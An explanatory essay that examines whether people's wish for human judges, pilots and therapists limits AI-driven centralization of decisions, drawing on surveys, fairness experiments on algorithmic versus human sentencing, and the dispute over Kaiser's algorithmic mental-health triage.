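# Do people want humans to keep control of sentencing, flying and therapy, and does that limit centralization?

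## What is the claim, and what would it limit?

Many people want humans to keep making certain decisions even where a machine could make them well. The standard examples are sentencing an offender, commanding an aircraft and treating a client in therapy. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, the economists Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) expect advanced AI to bring about centralization, the movement of decisions from many local people to one headquarters, owner or system. But they write that even where no law requires a human, people may still want humans in control of "consequential or meaning-laden decisions", and that such preferences "create de facto limits on full centralization". These limits hold because of what people accept, buy or vote for, whether or not a statute backs them.

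The claim takes up two sentences. Its examples are a judge for sentencing, a pilot during the critical phases of a flight, players on the field, and a human coach, poet or therapist. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite no survey, experiment or market data for any of them. The two sentences come at the end of a passage mostly about law: merger control, privacy rules, liability and professional licensing. When Hitzig and Brynjolfsson presented the work at a workshop in September 2025, they listed antitrust and licensing on their slides as limits on centralization and did not mention preferences. The claim is therefore a conjecture made in passing, and it runs counter to their main argument.

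The conjecture is that people may refuse to let a machine decide even if it decides as well as a person and headquarters could run it. This is interesting because the other reasons Brynjolfsson and Hitzig consider for decisions staying dispersed depend on technical limits. AI may remain worse than people at handling rare cases or reading a face, though they expect that gap to shrink. Signal delays can also keep decisions local. Radio messages from Earth take minutes to reach a rover on Mars, so it has to act without waiting for instructions.

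### The argument it qualifies

Hayek (1945) argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* that no planning board could ever have the information it would need to direct a whole economy. He was answering the economists Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner, who held in the 1930s that a board with enough information could do this by setting prices and production targets. Experts might gather scientific knowledge in one place, but much of economic life depends on knowledge of particular circumstances, such as which machine is idle, who has surplus stock, or which steamer is about to sail half empty. This knowledge changes daily and is spread among thousands of people. They can't pass it to the board as statistics, because statisticians have to lump together things that differ in place or quality, and the right decision may depend on those differences.

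Hayek concluded that the "man on the spot" should make the decision because he has the knowledge it requires, and that he should learn what he needs to know about everything else from prices. A manufacturer who sees the price of tin rise uses less tin, without having to learn whether a mine closed or somebody found a new use for the metal.

Suppose a company runs forty therapy clinics. At each one, an intake clinician chooses who will treat each new client. She holds the decision right, meaning the recognised authority to settle the matter. Hayek would approve, because she has local knowledge that head office doesn't have on file. She knows that one colleague is good with grieving teenagers and that another is close to burning out, and she can hear when a caller who claims to be fine isn't. Managers at head office still have a reason to want the decision for themselves, because one clinic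 has a two-month waiting list while another, ten minutes away, has empty hours, and no intake clinician sees both.

The need for coordination favours making decisions centrally, but local knowledge favours leaving them to the clinic. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig start from this tension and argue that AI weakens two obstacles that have kept such decisions local.

One obstacle to centralization was that local knowledge was hard to record. Software can now digitise old files, use transcripts to identify habits that skilled workers could never have described, and find patterns that nobody had noticed. If the clinic chain's head office matched recordings of intake calls with how each client later fared, it would learn much of what the intake clinician knew and some things she did not.

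The other obstacle is attention, because even with perfect files, no manager could weigh every new client against every therapist in forty clinics each morning. A program that takes in hundreds of pages at a time, and looks up the rest as needed, comes much closer. Once head office has the knowledge and the capacity to use it, it can benefit from coordinating the clinics, and there is less reason to leave the right to decide with the intake clinician. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, who back the argument with a formal model of ownership, predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less autonomy for local managers.

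Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, replies that AI could just as well bring headquarters' know-how to local managers. Others think Hayek's obstacle remains. The AI company Thinking Machines, in a statement that DBx (2026) quotes from a July 2026 Wall Street Journal report, held that productive knowledge is tacit, local and fleeting, and that any attempt to pool it for a "centralized intelligence" will meet the same problem central planners faced. If that is right, many decisions will stay local for Hayek's reasons, and a preference for human decision-makers will have less centralization to prevent. The preference matters most in the world that Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe, where the centre could make the decision well.

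### Automating, centralizing and removing the human

Talk of AI "taking over" a decision conflates three changes. A machine may begin to make the choice, which is automation. The right to make the choice may move from many places to one, which is centralization. And the person who used to judge the case may no longer be involved. In the clinic chain, each can happen without the other two.

Suppose the director of each clinic buys software that matches clients with therapists and tunes it to the local staff. The program picks a therapist, but the intake clinician still talks to every client and changes the pick when she disagrees. Each clinic has automated the choice without anyone losing a decision right to head office.

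The chain could also centralize fully without software, using only human staff. It could move a dozen experienced clinicians to head office, where they would take every call and assign every client for all forty clinics.

A clinic can even drop human judgment without a machine or a head office. It can assign each new client to the next therapist on a rota, without anyone considering that client's case.

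Mixtures are more likely in practice, and two matter for the claim. Each of the forty clinics could let its own software run unattended, on settings its director chose. Humans would no longer decide individual cases, but authority would stay dispersed. Alternatively, the chain could run one program for all forty clinics and keep an intake clinician in each to read out the result, with no power to change it. Clients would still hear the result from a person, but head office would make every decision.

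Businesses used the second kind of arrangement long before modern AI. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig recount that in the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies ran its shops from a central computer system that prescribed when to mix dough, which varieties to promote and when to hand out free samples. Each shop still had a manager, whose job, co-founder Debbi Fields said, was "to execute the plan – not to plan".

A case close to the clinic example is now before regulators in California. In July 2026 the National Union of Healthcare Workers (NUHW) filed a complaint about Kaiser Permanente, a large health insurer and care provider. According to NUHW (2026), licensed therapists in Northern California used to take calls from people seeking mental health care, spend 10 to 15 minutes on each, and decide what should happen next. Since January 2024, the union alleges, clerical staff have instead asked callers a set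 of structured questions, usually for less than three minutes, and an algorithm has determined where the caller goes. Most of the clerical jobs require only a high school diploma. Patients who think they have anxiety or depression can also fill in a fifteen-question web form. The union documented four occasions on which the form returned a referral within seconds. *Mental Health Workers Say Algorithmic Triage Is Hurting Patients* (Romeo, 2026) describes one Kaiser triage team that shrank from nine clinicians to three in just over three years, as some of the work moved to automated tools.

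Kaiser rejects this account. CalMatters' *Kaiser used an algorithm — not clinicians — to triage mental health patients* (2026) reports its spokesperson as saying that the web tool does not use AI to make clinical decisions, that licensed professionals still make those decisions, and that patients can always phone a person instead. The state regulator is investigating. The union is negotiating a contract with Kaiser and has an interest in the outcome.

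If the union's description is accurate, a caller who wanted to speak to a human reached a clerk who had little to do with the decision.

### What sort of human role, and in what sort of decision

Human control, in a sense strict enough to be useful, means that a person has both the authority and the practical ability to make or overturn a decision. Economists of organisations make the same distinction between formal and real authority. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) defines formal authority as the right to decide, while real authority depends on who has the information and the practical means to shape the outcome.

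A person can keep formal authority over a decision but lose actual control of it, even if the rules and her job description stay the same. An intake clinician who gets the software's pick as advice, and has fifteen minutes with the client, has the final say. This is a hybrid decision, in which a machine advises or drafts and a person decides. If the same clinician has to approve sixty picks an hour, with no reasons attached, she will end up rubber-stamping them, which means approving them formally without independent judgment.

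Who receives the advice also matters. *From Automation to Augmentation* (2026) distinguishes workplaces where the AI's output goes to the worker performing the task from those where it goes to a supervisor. The intake clinician is better equipped than before if she sees the recommendation first. But if a regional manager sees it first and asks her to explain every departure from it, the same software shifts real authority from her to the manager.

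Many people seem to care more about whether a human has the final say than about who does the work. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 US adults with experience of AI about 45 tasks that an AI agent might carry out for them. In open-ended answers, respondents often accepted an agent doing much of a task as long as a human stayed involved, kept oversight or had final authority. This demand is far weaker than wanting a human to do the whole job, and a company can meet it with far fewer humans.

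The phrase "consequential or meaning-laden" also covers two kinds of decision. A consequential decision has large effects on someone's life, liberty, health or income. A meaning-laden one has a value that depends partly on who performs it and why, as with blaming, comforting or competing. Landing an airliner in a crosswind is consequential, and most passengers presumably care only that it goes well. Chess is meaning-laden but not consequential. Computers play it better than any human, yet top players still earn a living from tournaments because, as *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) notes, part of what people want is to watch humans play. Sentencing is both, since it takes away years of someone's freedom and expresses a community's blame.

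This difference matters as machines improve. Someone who wants a human because the stakes are high may change their mind once the machine is safer (performance-based resistance), whereas someone who wants to be comforted by a person may not care how well the machine performs (principle-based resistance). Poets are also an odd fit in the list of examples because, unlike judges and pilots, they mostly don't make decisions for other people. Readers who insist on human poets keep poets in work, but they preserve human control only over decisions about poems.

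Evidence of a preference can be stated, meaning what people say they would choose, or revealed, meaning what they choose when the choice is real. A client might tell a pollster that a human should pick her therapist and then use the web form because it is available at midnight. Wheeler and colleagues point to a similar gap across the whole population. Half of US adults told the Pew Research Center in 2025 that they were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, while more than 70% of ChatGPT conversations now concern matters outside work. Both findings can be true because people can use AI and still worry about it.

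For a de facto limit, people's real choices should generally count for more than their stated opinions, because the limit is supposed to work through what people accept and buy. But opinions can matter too, because voters can turn them into law without ever paying more for the human option. And a choice reveals little when there was no alternative. If the clinic chain offers only the web form, the form's popularity doesn't show what clients would have preferred.

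### Three claims in one

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's two sentences contain three separate claims, and any of them could fail while the others held.

For the claim to hold, people must want humans in control of particular decisions, and want this strongly enough to act on it. It must also be clear whether they want a human to do the work, have the final say or merely be present.

It also has to last. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) summarises 2023 work by the economists Korinek and Juelfs, who proposed an earlier version of the idea. They suggested that priests, judges and lawmakers might hold "nostalgic jobs", which stay human long after machines can do them equally well or better. They also gave reasons to doubt that these jobs would stay human. If machines turn out to be much fairer judges, with less bias and noise, leaving verdicts to error-prone people may become untenable.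 And if robots are good enough, a congregation might not be able to tell whether its priest is human.

Finally, the preference has to disperse decision rights. The claim goes from wanting a human to sustaining "local agency", but a human need not be local. The dozen clinicians at head office would satisfy a client who insists on a human, and the intake clinician who reads out a result she cannot change would satisfy many callers. One company could employ every therapist in the country and script their sessions from a single office without asking any client to talk to a machine.

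## Which decisions do people say should stay with humans?

In July 2026 a team led by Rutgers University researchers asked 5,154 US adults how much they would let AI do in five decisions: hiring, lending, college admission, parole, and priority for medical procedures. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that, for each decision, fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final call without human supervision, and between 45% and 54% wanted no AI involved at all. The survey is the latest wave of the National AI Opinion Monitor, which began in October 2024.

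Between those two positions, 34% would let AI assist with hiring and 26% with parole, as long as it didn't make the final decision. Katherine Ognyanova, a co-author of the report, describes people as "somewhat comfortable with a role for AI". That fits about half of people at best on hiring and parole, because the other half want no AI involved. Many more people agree that AI shouldn't have the final say.

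The Monitor uses a quota sample, not a random one. The market research company PureSpectrum filled quotas for gender, age, race, ethnicity and region, and the researchers then reweighted the answers to match the population. Weighting can make up for a shortage of rural or older respondents, but it can't correct for traits nobody measured, such as being unusually at ease with computers. Still, the Monitor doesn't seem to have recruited unusually heavy users of AI. In the Monitor, 27% of respondents said they use AI every day, and in Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026), a February survey of a random sample, about 24% of adults used a chatbot at least once a day. This is only a rough check because the two surveys asked different questions.

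In the Rutgers survey, 72% of respondents had tried at least one major AI tool, up from 50% in November 2024, and the share of employed adults using AI for work rose from 32% to 44%. But Rutgers gives only 2026 figures for who should make the final call, so they can't show whether people have become more willing to let AI decide as its use has spread.

A comparison of users with non-users suggests that experience with AI might make people more willing to let it make decisions. Between June 26 and 29, 2026, YouGov asked 1,126 adult citizens from its opt-in panel what they would let AI do, in many cases specifying "without human review or oversight". Among workers who use AI at least daily, 59% would definitely or probably let it evaluate their job performance, compared with 8% of workers who never use it. For assigning daily tasks and setting schedules, the figures were 69% and 14%. Part of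 the gap must exist because people who like AI use it more, and a single poll can't separate that from the effect of experience.

People can only turn a machine down if they know that one is deciding. In the Monitor, 76% of respondents think employers should tell workers and applicants when AI is assessing them. The same share think companies should tell customers when AI decides their cases, and 77% think schools should tell students. Fewer than 6% disagree with any of these. A majority (59%) also wants strict regulation of AI, including 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans. The parties still agree on this even though, since late 2024, confidence that AI will act in the public interest has fallen from 56% to 44% among Democrats and risen from 45% to 56% among Republicans.

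### Any role, some help, or the final say

In June 2025, the Pew Research Center asked more broadly whether AI should play a big role, a small role or no role in various areas. It surveyed 5,023 adults recruited by random sampling of home addresses. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) reports that 74% accepted at least a small role for AI in forecasting the weather, 70% in searching for financial crimes, 66% in developing new medicines, 61% in identifying suspects in a crime and 46% in mental health support.

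Most people wanted AI to have no role in some other areas. For example, 73% wanted it to play no part in advising people about their faith in God. Axios' *Most Americans don't want AI doing everything* (2025) reports that in the same survey, 66% said AI should not judge whether two people could fall in love, and 60% opposed giving it a role in decisions about how to govern the country.

The 46% who supported "at least a small role" for AI would include someone who would only let software remind a depressed patient of an appointment, as well as someone who would let it conduct the therapy. Kennedy and colleagues found that no more than about a third wanted AI to have a big role in any area.

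Most Americans in the Pew data accept AI in police work, while about half of respondents to the Monitor want it to have no role in parole decisions. These findings are consistent, because software that identifies a suspect still leaves investigators, prosecutors and a court to decide what happens to him.

Support for letting AI decide alone can depend heavily on which answers a survey offers. Fewer than one in ten of the Monitor's respondents would let AI make final loan decisions unsupervised. In YouGov's June poll, 25% would definitely or probably let AI decide, without human oversight, whether they themselves got a mortgage or loan. The surveys took place within weeks of each other, and neither used a random sample. People may be more willing to let AI decide on their own loan than to make that a rule for everyone. It probably also matters that the Monitor's respondents could choose AI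 assistance, which suited people with a mild tolerance for AI, while YouGov's respondents could only say how willing they were to let it decide.

Answers to questions about advice vary just as much. In YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026), an April poll of 1,082 adult citizens from the same kind of panel, 8% said publicly available AI tools should be allowed to recommend how people should vote, and 73% said they should not. In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), a March survey of 1,000 adults, 37% said they would be very or somewhat comfortable using a chatbot "to help you decide which candidate to vote for". The voter keeps the final say in both cases, but a machine that recommends how "people" should vote sounds like propaganda, while using a chatbot to help make my own choice sounds more like looking something up.

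The April poll suggests that the public doesn't draw a clean line between advising and deciding. In that poll, 59% would forbid AI tools to give definitive medical diagnoses or treatment plans, and 54% would also forbid them to give medical information that stops short of a diagnosis. Meanwhile, 30% had used AI to get health advice and another 22% would consider it.

Some of these people must object to a service they use or would use. Others may have answered carelessly. The list also included weapons instructions and sexual images of children, which may have made people more inclined to object to other items, and a hurried reader might have taken the phrase about not providing a diagnosis to mean that the tool was withholding information. Still, Pew's February survey found that 20% of US adults use chatbots for medical advice.

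A few added details can make people refuse driverless cars more firmly. In a Pew Research Center (2026) survey, 43% of adults said they would be "not at all" comfortable riding in a driverless car, and another 28% said "not too comfortable". When YouGov asked in June whether respondents would let their family ride in one on a highway with no human oversight, 57% said they definitely would not.

We can learn little from comparing percentages across different polls. How items rank within a single poll is better evidence, because respondents answered them all in the same form.

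### High stakes and personal matters

In YouGov's June poll, workers were more likely to refuse to let AI make a decision when they had more to lose. 61% said they definitely would not let AI decide whether they or a coworker got laid off, compared with 49% for a raise or promotion, 42% for evaluating job performance, and 31% for assigning daily tasks and setting schedules. Of the tasks YouGov asked all adults about, flying a passenger plane drew the most refusals, at 65%. Among parents, 58% said they definitely would not let AI decide what medical treatment their child receives.

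The same concern with consequences appears in CBS News' *poll analysis on what things AI, rather than people, should do* (2026), based on a YouGov survey of 2,500 adults in mid-March. Americans were comfortable with AI proofreading and searching online, but less comfortable with it making medical diagnoses, doing their taxes, handling their finances or driving their taxis. Age made only a slight difference.

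People who object to AI doing their taxes presumably fear an expensive mistake, since hardly anyone wants tax preparation for the human contact. People object less to AI giving advice about money than to handing the money over to it. In the April poll, 39% would allow AI tools to offer advice on investments and finance, and 34% would not. It was the only one of the poll's fifteen items that more people would allow than forbid.

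Surveys about consequential decisions show a rough pattern. Most people accept AI for analysing data, a smaller and more variable share tolerate it as an adviser, and very few would give it the final say. The share who tolerate it as an adviser can be small, as it is for parole and hiring.

On matters such as faith and love, people often reject AI's advice as well as its decisions, so their worry can't be only that AI would have the last word. Large majorities wanted AI to play no role in advising people about God or predicting whether two people could fall in love, even though people would still make their own decisions. Some respondents may have thought AI would be bad at these jobs, or found the questions silly, so the answers don't prove that they would refuse an AI that did them well.

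The April poll found a similar pattern in film, where the stakes are much lower. Most respondents accepted AI for technical work, with 63% accepting it for visual effects and 65% for translating subtitles. Only 33% accepted AI writing the script, and 14% accepted replacing all the actors with AI-generated characters.

Mental health falls somewhere between the two kinds of decision. In Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,330 adults from a probability-based panel in February and March, 17% expected AI to have a positive effect on mental health and well-being over the next ten years, and 48% expected a negative one. For medical research and discoveries, 57% expected a positive effect. Annenberg asked how AI will affect mental health, not whether people would accept AI support, so respondents may have been thinking of lost jobs, lonely teenagers or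 chatbot companions. Someone could expect those effects to be bad and still accept a small role for AI in helping patients. In Pew's survey, 46% accepted such a role.

### Life and death in nine countries

These civilian surveys are all American. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) covers a narrower subject but includes nine countries, among them China and Taiwan. The polling company Ipsos surveyed 1,000 people in each country for the study between late January and early March 2026, using online panels with quotas for gender, age and region.

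Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate). Three were non-lethal, such as recommending safe evacuation routes. The three lethal uses, ordered from the least to the most done by the machine, were identifying targets for future air strikes, suggesting attacks during combat, and running a defence system that detects and destroys enemy units by itself. Respondents also rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that machines must "never be allowed to make decisions about life and death without human control". The table gives the average answers.

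| Country | AI identifies targets | AI suggests attacks | AI destroys units without a human | Agreement with "never" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 4.92 | 4.80 | 4.15 | 6.17 |
| Italy | 5.04 | 4.93 | 4.65 | 6.14 |
| UK | 4.67 | 4.45 | 3.89 | 6.13 |
| France | 5.03 | 4.93 | 4.42 | 6.12 |
| Finland | 4.93 | 4.58 | 4.22 | 6.12 |
| Spain | 5.22 | 5.12 | 4.87 | 6.09 |
| US | 4.85 | 4.83 | 4.31 | 6.05 |
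| Taiwan | 5.38 | 5.28 | 5.06 | 5.71 |
| China | 5.41 | 5.40 | 4.98 | 5.49 |

In every country, the system that kills without a human scored lowest of the six uses. Support fell more sharply between suggesting attacks and killing without a human than between identifying targets and suggesting attacks, though in Finland the two drops were almost equal. Many Americans make the same distinction between advising and deciding about hiring. Still, the autonomous system scored surprisingly well, with an average below 4, the middle of the scale, only in the UK. Germans agreed more strongly than anyone else that machines must never decide on life and death, yet on average they rated a machine that does so as slightly acceptable.

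The example probably explains part of this result. Jungherr and colleagues point out that they described a defensive system, which is a milder case than the attacking weapons that most worry campaigners. The phrase "enemy units" also may not make respondents think of human beings. The averages leave out people who didn't give a rating. In France, 28.5% of respondents chose "cannot assess" for all six uses, compared with 6.6% in China. People with stronger principled objections were more likely to give no rating, so the true level of acceptance may be lower than the averages in the table.

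People in China and Taiwan support the autonomous system most and endorse the principle least, although agreement with the principle is high there too. Jungherr and colleagues advise treating comparisons of country averages as approximate. They also found that only about 5% of the variation in overall support for military AI was between countries, so two people from the same country typically differed far more than the average German and the average Taiwanese. These results are about military AI, so they don't show whether people in Taiwan would let AI decide on parole.

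Jungherr and colleagues also examined the reasons behind people's answers more closely than the American polls did. Agreement that lethal autonomous weapons are wrong in principle hardly predicted overall support for the six uses. The best predictor was a belief that AI benefits society, followed by a hawkish view of military force. For the autonomous system alone, principled opposition did predict lower support, but the association with belief in AI's benefits was about four times as strong (standardised coefficients of −0.17 and 0.74). CBS News found a similar link in its own poll: people who wouldn't want AI handling their finances or driving their taxi were also more likely to oppose the military using it to analyse intelligence. If attitudes to hiring and parole work the same way, people's current opposition to AI making those decisions depends a good deal on their opinion of AI in general,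 and could weaken if that opinion improves.

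## Do people want a human judge to pass sentence?

Most experiments find that people consider a human judge fairer than a machine, though the margin is usually modest and a few studies find no preference or the opposite one. In the Rutgers survey, about half of respondents wanted no AI involved in parole, but some of them may have been picturing a crude or biased program. Researchers can address this problem in an experiment by giving everyone the same case with the same outcome, changing only who decides it, and comparing the reactions.

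### Measuring the gap

In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) gave each of 1,710 US adults one of three stories in which a 25-year-old man receives an unfavorable ruling. In the first, an arbitrator refuses him a refund for a $2,500 camera with a smudge on the lens. In the second, a court keeps him in jail before his trial because police found four pounds of marijuana in his car. In the third, he gets the maximum sentence of fifteen years for manslaughter because he waved a gun during a bank robbery and the teller, who he didn't know was in poor health, died of a heart attack.

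Some readers read that a human made the decision, and the rest read that an algorithm did. The two descriptions matched closely. In the bail story, the human judges were very experienced and the algorithm used advanced machine learning, but both had the same information about John and could predict "to a very high degree of accuracy" whether a defendant would flee or reoffend. Readers then rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that the procedure was fair.

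The human-AI fairness gap, the difference between the two groups' average ratings, was 0.47 points. In a second experiment, with 5,086 people and only the bail story, it was 0.58 points, or about a third of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely answers spread. With a gap of that size, many people who read about the algorithm still gave higher ratings than people who read about the human.

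In the first experiment, the gap was 0.35 for the refund, 0.41 for bail and 0.56 for the manslaughter sentence. Chance could explain differences this small, and Chen and colleagues describe the gap as consistent across the three stories, even though only sentencing required a moral judgment. But because the sample was split three ways, they couldn't rule out that the gap was half a point larger for sentencing than for refunds.

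Readers also rated the algorithm that imposed the maximum sentence about 4.4 on average, well above the 3.6 they gave the human arbitrator who refused the refund. They probably thought John deserved prison more than he deserved to lose his money. If so, the ratings partly reflect what people thought of the outcome. That can't explain the gap between the ratings for humans and algorithms, though, because the outcome was the same whoever decided.

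### What a hearing and an explanation add

In half of the stories, John got a hearing. He spoke either to a human judge in person or to a computer that transcribed his words for an algorithm, which assessed his credibility and emotions. Chen and colleagues also varied how easy the reasoning was to follow. Some readers learned that the decision-maker used a flowchart, so John could work out how much each factor had counted, while others learned that the process was too complex to describe in simple terms.

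In the bail experiment, people rated an algorithm as fairer when it held a hearing. A hearing raised fairness ratings by 0.29 points and an understandable decision raised them by 0.30, and neither helped the human judge detectably more than the algorithm. Readers rated an algorithm that offered both about as fair as a human judge who offered neither, an effect Chen and colleagues call "algorithmic offsetting".

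The comparison favors the machine, because a human judge who also holds a hearing and explains the decision regains most of the lead. Making up for the machine's disadvantage this way matters mainly where courts have too many cases to hear everyone, and a program could hold hearings that judges don't have time for.

Readers also estimated how often the decision-maker got cases right. They rated whether it had considered all the relevant facts, whether it understood John's perspective, and whether John would feel he had a good opportunity to make his arguments. Chen and colleagues used these answers to estimate how much each belief explained the algorithm's lower fairness ratings. If beliefs about accuracy explained the whole gap, a reader who thought the algorithm was right 80% of the time would give the same fairness rating as a reader who thought the human was right 80% of the time. The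 estimates were as follows.

| Belief about the decision-maker | Share of the fairness gap it accounts for |
|---|---|
| It decides accurately | 29% |
| It considers all the facts | 27% |
| It understands John's perspective | 12% |
| It gives John a voice | 2% |

A hearing raised the ratings, so people do care about being heard. But this can explain the gap only if they think John has less of a voice with a machine than with a human, and in the stories he had much the same chance to speak to either. Readers did, however, doubt the algorithm's accuracy more than the human's, even though the stories described both as highly accurate.

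Much of the resistance in this experiment therefore seems to be about performance. Chen and colleagues expect it to shrink, and perhaps reverse, where courts can show that an algorithm makes fewer mistakes. But their estimate rests on an untestable assumption, because they randomly assigned the type of judge but not what readers believed about it. A reader who found the idea of a robot judge offensive might have rated it less accurate for that reason. Together, the four beliefs still leave more than a quarter of the gap unexplained.

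### How much of the work must the human do?

A court is more likely to adopt hybrid decisions than to replace its judges. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2023), in *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines*, tested four ways of dividing decisions between humans and machines on 1,598 Americans from MTurk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The study used three settings from public administration, which were predicting where violent crime will occur to guide police patrols, admitting students to a school, and choosing where to settle refugees. Each participant read about the same division of work in all three settings, without learning how any case turned out, and rated its fairness from 1 to 7.

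| Who decides | Policing | School admissions | Refugee placement | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A human, without an algorithm | 4.51 | 5.15 | 5.00 | 4.89 |
| A human who sees the algorithm's assessment and always does their own | 5.02 | 5.29 | 5.29 | 5.20 |
| A human who usually relies on the algorithm alone | 4.74 | 4.86 | 4.94 | 4.84 |
| An algorithm that no human can override | 4.50 | 4.70 | 4.71 | 4.64 |

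On average, participants rated a human who decides without an algorithm the same as one who usually follows the algorithm and sometimes looks into a case. This suggests they didn't simply want as much human and as little machine involvement as possible. Usually following the algorithm is close to rubber-stamping, so a government could apparently keep an official who has the power to intervene but rarely uses it, and lose little in perceived fairness. School admissions were an exception. There, participants rated a human admissions board clearly above one that mostly followed the algorithm.

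All these differences are small, and even the algorithm without an override scored above the middle of the scale. The sample was 63% male and unusually well educated.

Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's findings on accuracy differ from those of Chen and colleagues. Their participants rated the human and the algorithm about equally accurate, so doubts about accuracy can't explain why the algorithm scored lower on fairness. The findings may differ because the researchers asked different questions. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach asked about the accuracy of a forecast, such as the risk of violent crime in part of a city, and many people will accept that a computer forecasts well. Chen and colleagues asked how often the decision-maker decides correctly. In a bail case, a reader could think a correct decision also depends on whether it is right to jail someone because of a forecast.

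People seem to think less of a judge who uses AI at all. In *Public Perceptions of Judges' Use of AI Tools in Courtroom Decision-Making*, Fine, Berthelot and Marsh (2025) recruited 1,800 Americans through the online panel Prolific, in equal numbers of Black, Hispanic and White participants. Half read about a bail decision and half about sentencing. The judge relied on expertise alone, combined it with an AI tool, or relied on the tool completely. On a five-point scale of procedural justice, or how fair people think the process is, the three judges scored 3.44, 3.35 and 3.21, in that order. On legitimacy they scored 3.32, 3.24 and 3.14.

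These drops look tiny partly because of how Fine and colleagues measured them. Most items on both scales concerned judges in general, such as whether "Judges are fair and impartial", and reading about one judge is unlikely to change anyone's view of the whole profession. Participants also picked words from a list to match what they had read, with each positive word adding a point and each negative word subtracting one. On this measure, the judge who relied on expertise scored 7.2, the one who combined it with AI 5.6, and the one who relied completely on AI 1.4. Participants thought worse of a judge who used AI for sentencing than of one who used it for bail.

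All three judges were human and had the legal power to decide. A human on the bench therefore doesn't satisfy people who know that the judge leaves the decision to a program. This suggests that a company or ministry would struggle to centralize sentencing and keep judges only to announce the results if the public found out.

It is less clear why the combination of human and algorithm ranked first in one study and second in the other. In Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's study, the best-rated officials always carried out a full analysis of their own, so the algorithm may have looked like an extra check. The judge in the other study used a tool as well as their own expertise, which sounds more like handing over part of the job. People may also expect a judge to need less help than an immigration officer.

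Fine and colleagues' figures do not fully support their conclusion that Black participants saw AI-assisted decisions as fairer than White and Hispanic participants did. Black participants gave higher ratings averaged over all three judges, including the one who used no AI. Their average for procedural justice was 3.39, against 3.32 among White and 3.30 among Hispanic participants. If AI had a special appeal for Black participants, a judge's use of it should have lowered their ratings less than it lowered those of other groups. The tests for this were inconclusive, although the groups' reactions on procedural justice did differ between bail and sentencing.

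The difference was clearer for trust. The more participants thought that judges trusted AI, the more they trusted it themselves, and this link was about 1.7 times as strong among Black participants as among White ones. This is a correlation, so persuading people that judges trust AI might not make them trust it more.

*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, describes a 2024 study by Kim and Peng that did find the racial difference. Americans in the study generally preferred human judges, but members of racial and ethnic minorities approved of AI judges more than the majority did.

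### Jurors who hear from both

People can think a human judge is fairer and still take a machine's advice. *Judges versus artificial intelligence in juror decision-making in criminal trials* (Watamura, Liu and Ioku, 2025) examines advice to jurors in Japan, where citizens sit with professional judges and help decide both the verdict and the sentence. In two experiments in December 2023, 1,735 and 1,731 Japanese adults played jurors in a murder case.

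In the first experiment, jurors read about a woman who strangled her husband in his sleep. Some read that he had regularly abused her, and others that she was fed up with him and his chronic illness. In the second, they read about a man who killed his elderly mother, either because she had terminal cancer and wanted to die or because he resented pressure to leave the house. A judge and an AI gave the jurors opposite recommendations, one for prison and the other for a suspended sentence. The jurors then gave their own decision on a scale from 1 (suspended sentence) to 8 (prison).

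Whether the judge or the AI recommended prison made no detectable difference to jurors' ratings. Watamura and colleagues had predicted that in the sympathetic cases jurors would give more weight to the judge, and so lean further toward prison when the judge recommended it. Those cases seem to need a person who can understand the defendant's suffering. The circumstances mattered a great deal, with average ratings of 3.4 for the abused wife and 5.2 for the resentful one, and 3.6 and 6.0 for the two versions of the son.

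This could mean that jurors respected both opinions equally, or that they ignored both and reacted to the story. The experiments had no group of jurors who received no recommendations, which would have helped to distinguish these explanations. Watamura and colleagues also excluded about half of the participants because they answered questions about the story's details incorrectly. The remaining 787 and 860 participants were still enough to detect a small effect.

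The jurors also kept the final say, so they could give an AI's opinion the same weight as a judge's and still object to an AI passing sentence. The result fits the surveys in which Americans are more willing to accept AI help than AI decision-making, although the jurors seem more open to an AI's advice on punishment than those Americans were on parole.

Watamura and colleagues cite other experiments with mixed results. In one by Hayashi and colleagues, about a robbery and killing, people acting as jurors deferred to both human experts and AI, but more to the humans when a heavier sentence was at issue. In an earlier experiment by Watamura, participants watched trial clips. They trusted a robot judge that showed empathy for the defendant as much as they trusted a human judge, and accepted its sentence as readily.

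### The person facing the penalty

In the experiments so far, people assessed somebody else's case or an official procedure. A defendant may care more about getting a light sentence than about how a procedure looks. In *Judged by Robots* (Locci and Massoni, 2025), people who had broken a rule chose who would punish them, with real money at stake.

The study used a game played in groups of five. Four players each received 200 points and decided how many to put into a common project. Each point put in returned half a point to each of the four, so the group did best if everyone gave everything, but each player did better by holding back. Anyone who gave less than 200 points broke the rule and received a penalty. The rule-breaker could leave the penalty to a computer or to the fifth player, an observer who contributed nothing and acted as judge.

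The game had three versions. In one, the computer and the observer had to apply the same published table of penalties, so the choice between them made no difference to the amount. In another, the computer picked at random between a mild table and a severe one, while the observer could choose either. In the last, players didn't know in advance how large the penalty would be.

Rule-breakers preferred the computer when they had held back a lot and it was uncertain how severe the punishment would be. In the version with two tables, a player who gave nothing lost 195 points under the mild table and 250 under the severe one, a difference worth about €2 if that round counted for payment. The computer would pick the severe table half the time, but a human who disapproved of freeloading might pick it every time, which may explain the preference.

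Such a player may only be avoiding an angry human and have no view about who ought to punish people. The "algorithm" was also just a table and a random draw, much simpler than an AI that weighs a defendant's character. Still, the choices affected what people were paid, so they are revealed preferences.

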